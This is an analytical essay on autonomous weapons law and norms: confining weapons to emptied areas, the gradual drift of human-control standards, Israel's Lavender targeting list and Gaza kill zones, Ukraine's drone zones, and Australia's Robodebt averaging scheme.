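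Lin and colleagues concluded that confining autonomous weapons to emptied areas only postpones the problem of telling combatants from civilians, though they thought it added a layer of protection and deserved more study. That seems fair. The approach works best when the targets are weapons that civilians don't own, such as tanks and missile launchers.

### Deserts and the high seas

The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher defended autonomous weapons in 2013. Brehm quotes two uses they considered unproblematic: an attack on a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, and an attack launched from warships on the high seas, far from any shipping route. They accepted that the weapon would need limits on where it could go and for how long, because "few areas are always completely devoid of civilians".

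The case for confining autonomous weapons to emptied areas gains support from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which says that the rules on attacks bind people and "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves". A 2019 policy note from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, quotes the passage. An artillery shell cannot tell a tank from a bus, so the gunner complies with the law by aiming it at a tank. Similarly, a commander with good grounds to believe that the only vehicles in a stretch of desert are enemy tanks could lawfully send a weapon that recognises only tanks. On this reasoning, the commander has already distinguished civilians from targets, so the objection that the machine cannot do so misses the point.

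Brehm accepts a fair amount of this argument. In her 2017 study, she writes that a commander can arguably presume that objects with the shape and heat signature of enemy tanks are lawful targets, within a suitably restricted area and for a limited time. She adds that this presumption weakens as the area grows, the weapon stays active for longer, or the profile becomes broader, and is especially doubtful when the profile includes human shapes.

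Some invented numbers show why time matters as much as place. Suppose a patrol has just confirmed that 100 square kilometres of desert are empty, and that one person wanders in every ten hours on average. If people arrive at random, the chance that nobody has entered after *t* hours is:

chance the area is still empty = e^(−t/10)

The chance that nobody has entered the area is 90% after one hour, 55% after six hours and 9% after a full day. Doubling the area roughly doubles the number of arrivals, so it has about the same effect as doubling the time. Operators can rely on the patrol's report for a weapon that finds its tanks and expires within an hour, but somebody must keep checking the area if the weapon waits in the desert for a week.

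The law is unclear about when the checking has to happen. Brehm describes two readings of the word "attack". On the narrow reading, each target the weapon selects is a new attack that a person has to assess, which leaves almost no room for autonomy. On the broad reading, the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so a single assessment covers everything it does afterwards. A commander could then make an honest judgement on Monday and kill someone on Friday based on it. Other lawyers take a middle position. Peter Margulies, for example, would allow the weapon to select targets by itself, but only within limits of space and time and with frequent human reviews.

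The International Committee of the Red Cross also favours limits, but not as a substitute for distinguishing civilians from combatants. In 2018 it said that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. By May 2021 it was calling on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It recommended restricting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use, and confining them to situations where civilians are not present.

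Both the Navy report and the Red Cross proposal would therefore keep these weapons away from civilians, but for different purposes. In the Navy report, the empty area justifies letting a robot shoot people it cannot identify. Under the Red Cross proposal, a weapon could not target people even in an empty area. A farmer who turned out to be there could still die if he was standing next to a tank, but that risk is much smaller than the risk of being targeted himself.

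### Brehm's objection to work-arounds

Maya Brehm, who wrote the 2019 note for Article 36, calls the emptied area a "work-around". If nobody can guarantee that the weapon will attack only lawful targets, its users change its surroundings instead, by removing everyone from the area where it operates and tightly controlling who gets in. A 2017 paper from an international panel on autonomous weapons called this approach "boxed autonomy".

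She grants that armies already do this with existing weapons, as when they fence and mark minefields. Her main worry is that once an area is supposed to be empty, people found in it may have to demonstrate that they are not targets. This shift in the burden of proof could be "subtle but significant", and over time it could weaken the protection of everyone caught up in war, including people who have never been near an autonomous weapon.

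Brehm presents the reversed burden as a risk and does not cite an autonomous weapon that has already produced it. The risk is still credible, because the burden had already shifted in Vietnam's free-fire zones, in the defence of East Germany's minefields and in the design of the SGR-A1 sentry gun. Only the gun could arguably be called autonomous, so the shift appears to come from declaring the area empty, whatever weapon is used there.

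The objection is much weaker against Schmitt and Thurnher's examples. If a weapon attacks only tanks in an empty desert, people there don't have to prove that they aren't targets. A target profile loose enough to include lorries could put that burden on a family travelling in one, but the user can fix this by tightening the profile. Brehm herself accepts that autonomous weapons aimed at objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances, which she says states have yet to define.

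Her note gives a second example, which involves no fence. If an autonomous weapon cannot reliably recognise medical personnel, its users could ask medics to carry something a sensor can read, such as a radio beacon, and program the weapon never to fire at it. This would probably make medics with working beacons safer.

Beacons that identify medics could endanger those who don't have one. Medics are protected because of the work they do. The red cross on an armband only makes that protection visible, so a medic who has lost the armband or is wearing an enemy uniform is still protected. But if soldiers come to expect a beacon, they may treat its absence as evidence that a person is not a medic. A medic's signal may be missing because the battery has run out or an army is jamming it, and a village doctor who starts treating the wounded may never have heard of the scheme.

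A beacon protects medics without reducing anyone else's protection if its signal can only stop attacks that would otherwise be lawful. But if the weapon treats a missing beacon as part of the grounds for attacking, everyone without one is worse off than before. Both designs could use the same hardware, so an outsider would have to read the targeting rules to tell them apart.

Brehm's final objection is that work-arounds set the standard too low. People judge a fence around a minefield by whether it makes an existing weapon less dangerous, but she thinks a new weapon should improve on what soldiers can already do. An army could answer that robots save the lives of its own troops. That benefit is real, but emptying the area forces other people to leave their homes, and the law on evacuating civilians exists partly because armies have used evacuation as a pretext for driving them out.

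### When the area is too well sealed

In a 2017 study, Brehm raises another legal difficulty, which grows as an area is more thoroughly cleared. Soldiers in battle may attack enemy fighters simply for belonging to the enemy force, whereas police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. Armed forces sometimes both fight and police in the same war, and lawyers disagree about how to decide which rules apply.

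Some of them, and guidance from the Red Cross, take into account how much control a force has over the area and the people in it. An army that has fenced an area, covered it with cameras and posted troops around it can probably arrest an intruder, so on this view it has less reason to kill one, even an enemy soldier. A claim to control a zone perfectly could therefore support stricter rules inside it. The point is contested, and most experts at a Red Cross meeting in 2012 did not think that control over an area was decisive.

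Sentry robots that guard a base or a border in peacetime raise a related problem. A human guard may shoot an attacker to save their own life, but replacing the guard with a robot removes that danger, and with it a key justification for shooting. Brehm also argues that cameras and sensors make ignorance harder to excuse, because a state that watches an area day and night can hardly claim that no human was paying attention when a child walked in.

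Neither problem arises in open desert, which is empty because nobody lives there, not because an army controls it. This is another reason Schmitt and Thurnher's examples are easier to defend than a cleared village.

### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object more to what the process of killing with autonomous weapons does to people than to where the weapons operate. Supporters such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin argue that a machine without anger or fear will commit fewer atrocities. Renic and Schwarz reply that much of the worst killing in history was done calmly, by officials who sorted people into categories and then had them killed one category at a time.

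Renic and Schwarz draw their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes that weaken moral restraint: someone in authority approves the violence, the work becomes a routine that leaves few moments for doubt, and the victims cease to seem human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three. The computer serves as the authority, operators with seconds to respond concentrate on procedure, and the system represents a person as data that match a profile to some percentage. They see earlier signs of this in the body count in Vietnam and in the American drone programme. Barack Obama said he had to remind those involved in the programme that "this isn't target practice".

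One of their historical examples is the Second Boer War, in which British forces swept the South African countryside to deprive guerrillas of support and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Clearing out civilians came to dominate the last phase of the war. The clearance was the main harm to those civilians, and it would have been no better for them if the army had been clearing the area for autonomous weapons.

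The historical argument shows that calm, orderly killing can be monstrous, but not that machines make it more likely, since people did all the killing in its examples. Renic and Schwarz say explicitly that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. A machine could also restrain killing. The 2008 Navy report describes a hypothetical robot that detects children through the wall of a house and refuses an order to attack the house. Whether anyone builds it depends on what buyers ask for, and a buyer who plans to use it only where no children are supposed to be has little reason to pay for that feature.

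Renic and Schwarz's best argument is that uncertainty about people's status, which is common in war, gives soldiers room to hesitate and sometimes to hold their fire. Declaring an area empty settles the status of everyone inside it in advance. This matters mainly because such declarations are not always true.

### Standards that nobody chose

Brehm fears that protective rules could change without anyone deciding to change them. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, offer a theory of how that might happen. They define a norm broadly, as a standard of what counts as appropriate. Scholars of international relations usually study fundamental norms, such as human rights or the taboo on nuclear weapons, and assume that these emerge from public argument. Bode and Huelss draw attention to procedural norms, an organisation's everyday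 standards for doing a job efficiently.

Their theory is roughly that engineers and soldiers settle many small questions as they develop, test and train with a weapon, such as how long an operator gets to object to a target. They choose what works, and those choices spread because they are useful. After a while people regard them as the proper way to do things. By the time diplomats discuss what "human control" should mean, existing practice has given it a meaning, and a stricter one looks unrealistic. Nobody in this account intends to weaken a rule, and most of the process happens out of public view.

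Their main example is the American drone programme, which they argue came to seem legitimate because it was efficient and kept its pilots safe. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes. The poll is weak evidence because the question was about strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US", which assumes what critics of signature strikes dispute. A single poll also can't show whether people's views had changed.

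Navies and armies automated air defence long ago. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can detect and fire at a target without a person approving the shot. The 2008 Navy report says that the laws of war and rules of engagement generally require human "eyes on target". It notes that the Phalanx already operates without them, which raises the question of how strictly to apply the requirement. The report suggests that the requirement might be relaxed because the Phalanx is a last defence against missiles about to hit the ship, or because well-tested targeting software could count as a proxy for human eyes.

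The second reason doesn't depend on missiles or ships, so it would apply equally to a robot in a city. This is close to Bode and Huelss's prediction that an accepted practice in one narrow setting becomes an argument for loosening the rule everywhere. But the report records three academics exploring ideas, so it shows only that the argument was available in 2008, not that any military had adopted it.

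The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, shows what can go wrong when people are inside the target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The crew was formally in control but had little to go on except the computer's classification.

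### What would show that a norm had moved?

The Patriot deaths do not prove the theory by themselves. Everybody involved regarded them as terrible mistakes, which suggests that the standard against shooting down friendly aircraft still held. But the standard for the crew may have changed, from identifying an aircraft to checking that the computer had identified it. To show this, a researcher would need records from before and after automation, including how much time crews had to decide, which independent sources they consulted and how often they overruled the machine. Sharkey's five levels of human control would provide a rough scale. At one end, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Towards the other, a program picks the target and gives the person a limited time to veto it.

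Such records would show a change in behaviour, but people often break rules that they still accept. Who gets blamed is better evidence that a norm has changed. If a unit reprimands crew members for slowness when they insist on a second source, and promotes those who approve every target within five seconds, it has a new standard, whatever is written in its manual.

Lies also show whether a rule still has force. In Operation Speedy Express, a battalion commander invented enemy contact to make an observer fire on a populated village. He defeated the rule that protected the village, but it still constrained him enough that he needed an excuse. When officers no longer bother with an excuse, the norm has probably gone.

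Innocent explanations must also be ruled out. An exception may have been sensible from the start. The requirement that a human check each target exists mainly to protect people, and an incoming missile has nobody inside, so using the Phalanx against one may never have conflicted with the rule's purpose. Technology can also improve until less checking is needed. And sometimes people change a rule openly, after an argument. When the Pentagon adopted the presumption of civilian status in 2023, it made a norm more protective through the sort of deliberation that Bode and Huelss think scholars overrate.

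Their theory is hard to refute because almost any new practice could be an emerging norm. They acknowledge that the practices they describe do not amount to customary law. Too few states have the weapons, and custom requires states to believe that the law permits or demands what they are doing. They argue that the practices nonetheless create a status quo that is harder to challenge. The evidence so far makes this plausible for air defence, where states have lived with automatic firing for decades, but for weapons that hunt people in supposedly empty areas, the theory is still mostly a warning about what could happen.

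### The American directive and the UN talks

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Under the revised text, a weapon must complete its attack within the area and period that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive does not require the area to be empty of civilians, though the law of war still applies there.

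The directive also contains a small example of an exception that grew. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The 2012 version exempted supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack, so long as they did not select people as targets. The 2023 version extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The original exemption made sense because sailors might die while someone waited for permission to fire. That reason does not apply to an uncrewed boat, so the extension needs a different one, presumably that the boat is valuable. Officials made this change in a published document that anyone could object to, so it is not quite the silent drift that Bode and Huelss describe, but an accepted defensive practice still became the template for a wider one.

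Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement. Before the November conference in Geneva, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

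They did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported on 21 November that the countries had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened text to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

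The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

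Bode and Huelss had warned that this might happen, and that established practice would make binding rules harder to agree on. The result fits their prediction but is weak evidence for it, because countries that lead in a weapon have long disliked treaties that restrict it, and the self-interest of Russia and the United States is enough to explain the outcome. Activists say armies have used drones that can choose and strike targets on their own, but only in a few places so far. If that is right, a treaty could still be agreed before the practice becomes established.

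Even a binding ban would depend on how states defined the weapon. According to Article 36, a position paper that the German army published in 2019 limited its definition to weapons whose primary purpose is to use lethal force against people, excluding those aimed mainly at objects. The weapon also had to perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide and act with no human influence or control, then evaluate what it had done and learn from it. A sentry gun that shot every human shape in a fenced field without learning from it would fall outside this definition.

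## Target lists and drone kill zones in Gaza and Ukraine, 2022–2026

Israel's Lavender system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be fighters, and officers decide how high a score makes someone a target. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender, because it does not fire weapons. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) made the system public in April 2024, reporting the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call. All six had worked with AI targeting in the war that began after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023.

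### How Lavender made its list

Before that war, the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it was willing to bomb at home with civilians around them. An officer first had to establish who the man was, where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October, the officers said, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. But Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so its analysts did not know who they were.

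Lavender supplied the names. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar features. Nearly everyone received a rating from 1 to 100. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a few confirmed members and many people whose status is unknown, so it has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A high score means that someone's data resemble a fighter's, which falls short of evidence that he fights.

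Outsiders don't know exactly which features raised a person's Lavender score. Human Rights Watch (2024) points to a 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a very similar "target machine". The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of phone and address, the war itself would have raised people's scores, because the fighting drove most of Gaza's residents from their homes and, according to one of Abraham's sources, residents changed phones all the time.

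About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for general use. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

The true number could have been higher, because the staff had checked for affiliation with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

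One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. He checked only that the target was a man, on the assumption that the military wings had no women. That check could not catch what he called the most common mistake, which happened when a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

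B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and he had lost people himself. Ronald Arkin makes a similar argument for autonomous weapons. It has some merit, because a grieving analyst might well have mistaken young men for fighters. But the army could have used the system and still had people check its targets carefully. The officers said it dropped that check to save time.

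Two of the sources said the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member Lavender marked. For a battalion or brigade commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100.

### Moving the threshold

When a day produced no targets with high enough scores, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Commanders were shouting for more.

Suppose a city has 2,000 fighters and officers can set the threshold at a score of 90, 80 or 70.

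| Threshold | People listed | Fighters | Others | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 43% |

The behavior of the city's residents is the same in every row. The people added at each step are also less likely to be fighters than the people on the list as a whole. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 2,000 names, of which only 300 (15%) are fighters. A hand-checked sample that showed 90% accuracy at the highest threshold would therefore not show how accurate the list is at the lowest, and Abraham does not mention a new sample being checked each time the threshold changed.

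A looser definition can hide the loss of accuracy. Suppose that 300 of the 600 others in the middle row are police officers and civil defence workers. If the operator decides that they count as Hamas operatives, the measured accuracy of that list rises from 70% to 85%, even though the people on it are the same. Something like this seems to have happened. B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He objected that it would be a shame to waste bombs on them.

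A year later, The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israeli target officers were apparently content with an 80% probability. This may be consistent with the earlier figure if 80% was the lowest probability officers would accept for one person and 90% was the average across the list.

### The army's denial and the later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed in it did not make anyone eligible for attack. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives".

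That last denial is hard to believe. In a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. Even if it was a different tool, the army had a system of the kind it says it doesn't use.

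The army's account of the database has stronger support. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Sixteen of them described a set of databases, including Lavender, that held the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Some officers would confirm a target only after overhearing him talk about his role in the military wing. Three officers said other units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because he was listed in Lavender. The army replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it.

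The army probably had a rule requiring independent checks that some units followed and others ignored, which would make both accounts partly true. The Times investigation supports Abraham on the most important point, but only for some units. The 90% accuracy figure and the 20-second check still rest mainly on his sources.

A documentary released in September 2026 adds testimony but not much independent confirmation. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *'NAZA'* that they filmed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that Abraham had already published some of the accounts in articles. The title is the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer describes listening to hundreds of families going about their evenings before he cleared the strikes that hit them. The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims* reported that the army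 did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Which came first, the machine or the rule?

Israel's military raised its limit on civilian deaths before Lavender's list was in general use. Kingsley reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Hamas gunmen were still inside Israel, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected to hurt no civilians, and the limit rarely reached 10. The army approved Lavender's list about two weeks after the 7 October order, so the higher limit was a policy decision. A senior officer said the military made it because Israel believed its existence was at stake.

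The army told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed, and told the Guardian that its legal policy had not. Both can be true, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. A standing allowance of 20 civilian deaths is still difficult to defend as proportionate, since the death of one junior fighter seldom brings much military advantage. The army says it never assesses proportionality by category, but Abraham's sources say it did.

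A limit on each strike also does not limit the total. If the army had bombed all 37,000 people on the list and used the full allowance every time, it could have killed 740,000 civilians, nearly a third of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit on any strike. The actual toll was far lower. On 8 October the high command capped the number of civilians put at risk at 500 per day, but it removed the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, the lawyer who defended using autonomous weapons in empty deserts, told the Times that officers might have read the cap as a quota. From 5 November, officers needed special approval to strike a junior fighter who posed no immediate danger if the strike put more than 10 civilians at risk. By late January they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 people, although the rules remained much looser than before the war.

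The army adopted the list to meet a demand for speed. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets." *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 a day in the 51-day war of 2014.

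Ben Daniel's better argument is that an air force can flatten a district without a target list, but a list gives each bomb a named target and so makes mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions. His claim that Israel could not have killed on such a scale in Gaza without AI goes too far, since the United States bombed Laos on an enormous scale with the help of two IBM computers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the Israeli army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

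The limits of the machines mattered most in the choice of where to attack. Israel's surveillance could easily link a person to a family home, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when he arrived there. Finding him anywhere else was harder. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," one officer told Abraham. The army confined its strikes on junior fighters to the homes where their children slept, because its tracking worked best there. An honest restriction would have confined the machines to places where their mistakes did little damage.

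Weak sensors also distorted estimates of how many civilians would die. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared the number of working phones in each with the number before the war. If a fifth of the phones in a sector still worked, officers typically assumed that a fifth of the residents of any building there remained. This method counted civilians with flat phone batteries as having left, even though Israel had cut off Gaza's power lines.

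On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a house on the edge of Gaza City. It said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war, so at one-fifth occupancy the formula would predict about three people. Relatives had moved in, however, and there were 52 people inside, at least 42 of whom died, according to two brothers who survived. Kingsley found that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Its officers therefore had almost no way to find out that the model was wrong, although American special operations officers had been warning them about it since November.

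### The line at Netzarim

In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published soldiers' accounts of a much cruder system. The army had turned the Netzarim corridor into a military zone about seven kilometres wide that cut Gaza in two from Israel to the sea. *No Civilians–Everyone's a Terrorist* (Kubovich, 2024) reports that troops shot Palestinians who crossed a line around the corridor, though the line appeared on no map and in no official order.

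An officer from Division 252 told Haaretz that the kill zone extended "as far as a sniper can see". The zone's boundary therefore moved with the sniper, and the zone grew when the sniper was higher up or the air was clearer. In Vietnam, a province chief had at least approved the boundaries of a free-fire zone, and some villagers could read the leaflets about it.

*Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians* quotes a soldier who said his battalion commander told troops, "Anyone crossing the line is a terrorist", with no exceptions. Another soldier, quoted by Common Dreams, said commanders told troops that a person who comes there knows he shouldn't, so if he comes anyway, he must be a terrorist. The soldier didn't believe this and thought the people who came were mostly poor and had few choices. The commanders' reasoning also fails on its own terms, because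 it assumes people know where the line is when no one has shown them.

The army then counted the dead as enemies. In one incident a commander announced that his troops had killed 200 militants, when only 10 were confirmed as known Hamas operatives. Some of the other 190 may also have been militants whom the army lacked the intelligence to confirm, but nothing reported about them justified calling them that. The officer from Division 252 said that the army's published figures had led divisions to compete, so that if one killed 150 people, the next aimed for 200. American officers in the Mekong Delta had also competed over body counts.

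Haaretz's earlier investigation, *Israel Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza*, describes a case that outsiders could partly check. The army announced that an aircraft had killed a terrorist who had fired a rocket at Ashkelon. Al Jazeera later broadcast footage showing four men in civilian clothing walking together along a wide path.

TAG24's *Israeli soldiers describe indiscriminate killings of Gaza civilians in new media report* says that the army rejected the Netzarim accusations in a statement to the news agency AFP and said its operations there followed proper procedures. This doesn't really answer the soldiers' claim that the line existed outside the official orders. No sensor or software made the line necessary. The soldiers blamed their commanders, one of whom, Brigadier General Yehuda Vach, told subordinates that "there are no innocents in Gaza", according to Middle East Eye.

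Officers in the 2026 documentary describe similar killings elsewhere in Gaza, in no-go zones near food distribution centres. The army did not disclose the zones' boundaries to residents. "They have to learn with blood," one officer says. The United Nations said in 2025 that more than 400 Palestinians had died while seeking aid. Israel acknowledged that civilians had been harmed at the centres and said it had changed its rules of engagement. After the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew behind a "yellow line" that left them holding roughly half of Gaza. The army began to mark the line with yellow concrete blocks, which make it easier to see, but a person who crosses it may still be a civilian.

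Frankel and Magdy (2026) reported in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* that the Israeli army announced its first criminal investigations into its troops' conduct in the war in August 2026. The investigations concern the deaths of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics. Neither covers the target lists or the Netzarim line.

### Ukraine's drone zone

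The kill zone in Ukraine resulted from the range of drones, and no headquarters had to declare it. Both armies fly large numbers of cheap drones that pilots steer by live video. In February 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry set out a plan for a belt 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which Russian soldiers could not move without losses. By the end of that year, soldiers commonly described a danger zone reaching about 20 kilometres behind the front, and further in places.

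Jamming often cuts the video link as the drone approaches, so engineers added automated terminal guidance. The pilot locks on to a target on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the pilot's screen has gone blank. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%.

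The software helps the drone hit the target the pilot chose, but it does not help establish what that target is. It may also prevent the pilot from fulfilling the duty to call off a mistaken attack, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot see a child get out of the car or turn the drone away. Here the limits of the technology did drive the change, although a designer could reduce the harm by having the drone abort when the link fails.

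Many civilians, a disproportionate number of them old, still live within reach of the drones. They drive to work, cycle to the shop and wait for buses, and local authorities have hung nets over some roads to protect them. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded more than twice as many civilian casualties from short-range drones in 2025 (577 killed and 3,288 injured) as in 2024 (226 killed and 1,528 injured). In its count up to April 2025, nearly nine in ten of the casualties were in Ukrainian-controlled territory. The rest were in areas under Russian occupation, so Ukrainian drones are probably killing civilians as well, though far fewer.

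Both armies tend to treat movement near the front as military. That is usually correct right at the front, but not in the city of Kherson, where thousands of civilians live across the river from Russian positions. Telegram channels linked to the Russian military declared parts of the city a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the area amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians.

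Drone pilots in Kherson can't easily blame poor sensors for whom they strike, because they have cameras. In the Mekong Delta or over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, operators could often say that nobody had been able to see who was there. A drone pilot following a cyclist down a street can see quite well, and if he strikes anyway, it is most likely because he was ordered to or chose to.

Ukraine also gives its drone units points for confirmed hits, and the units exchange these points for equipment. The system resembles the body count, but units must submit video, so they cannot simply make up a number. The video may still not show whether a man in dark clothing was a soldier.

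### American rules since 2025

The United States also loosened its rules in this period, although no new machine required it. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed the limits on strikes outside conventional war zones, giving commanders more authority to approve strikes and a wider range of people to target. In September he told generals and admirals that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement", a phrase he used again in the first days of the war with Iran. The cuts to the civilian-harm programme came from the same policy. Hegseth presented all this as a way to make the military more lethal.

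Speed became a larger part of the American case for software in 2026. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using AI tools to do in seconds what had sometimes taken days, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. B. also made the final decision in Gaza, spending 20 seconds on each target. The public evidence doesn't show how long American officers took to decide, or how often they rejected targets the software had helped them find. Early reports on the Minab school strike did not establish whether the target came from software. If it did, a quick human approval would have been little protection, because the officer would probably have been looking at the same outdated intelligence.

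Israel still uses target lists. The introduction to Woodcock and Rehak's interview, published in September 2026, describes Lavender as searching for potential bombing targets in Lebanon as well as Gaza.

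## Rules changed for machines in welfare offices and on the roads, 1920s–2026

When Lavender produced too few names, Israeli officers lowered the score needed to make someone a target. The Australian government had a milder version of this problem in 2015, when it wanted to recover far more money from welfare recipients than its staff could find by checking cases one at a time. Its scheme, soon known as Robodebt, replaced the legal test with one a computer could apply to data the government already had.

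### How Robodebt worked

Australians on benefits reported their earnings each fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. The tax office knew roughly what people had earned over a year, but not in which fortnights. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

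If the two differed, the recipient had to explain why. If they could not, the department decided that they owed a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, according to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no other income. She earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. The table uses an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200.

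| Each fortnight on benefits | Using her real income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but she received no benefits then, so this does not cancel the first error.

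Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, a policy expert who advised the later royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

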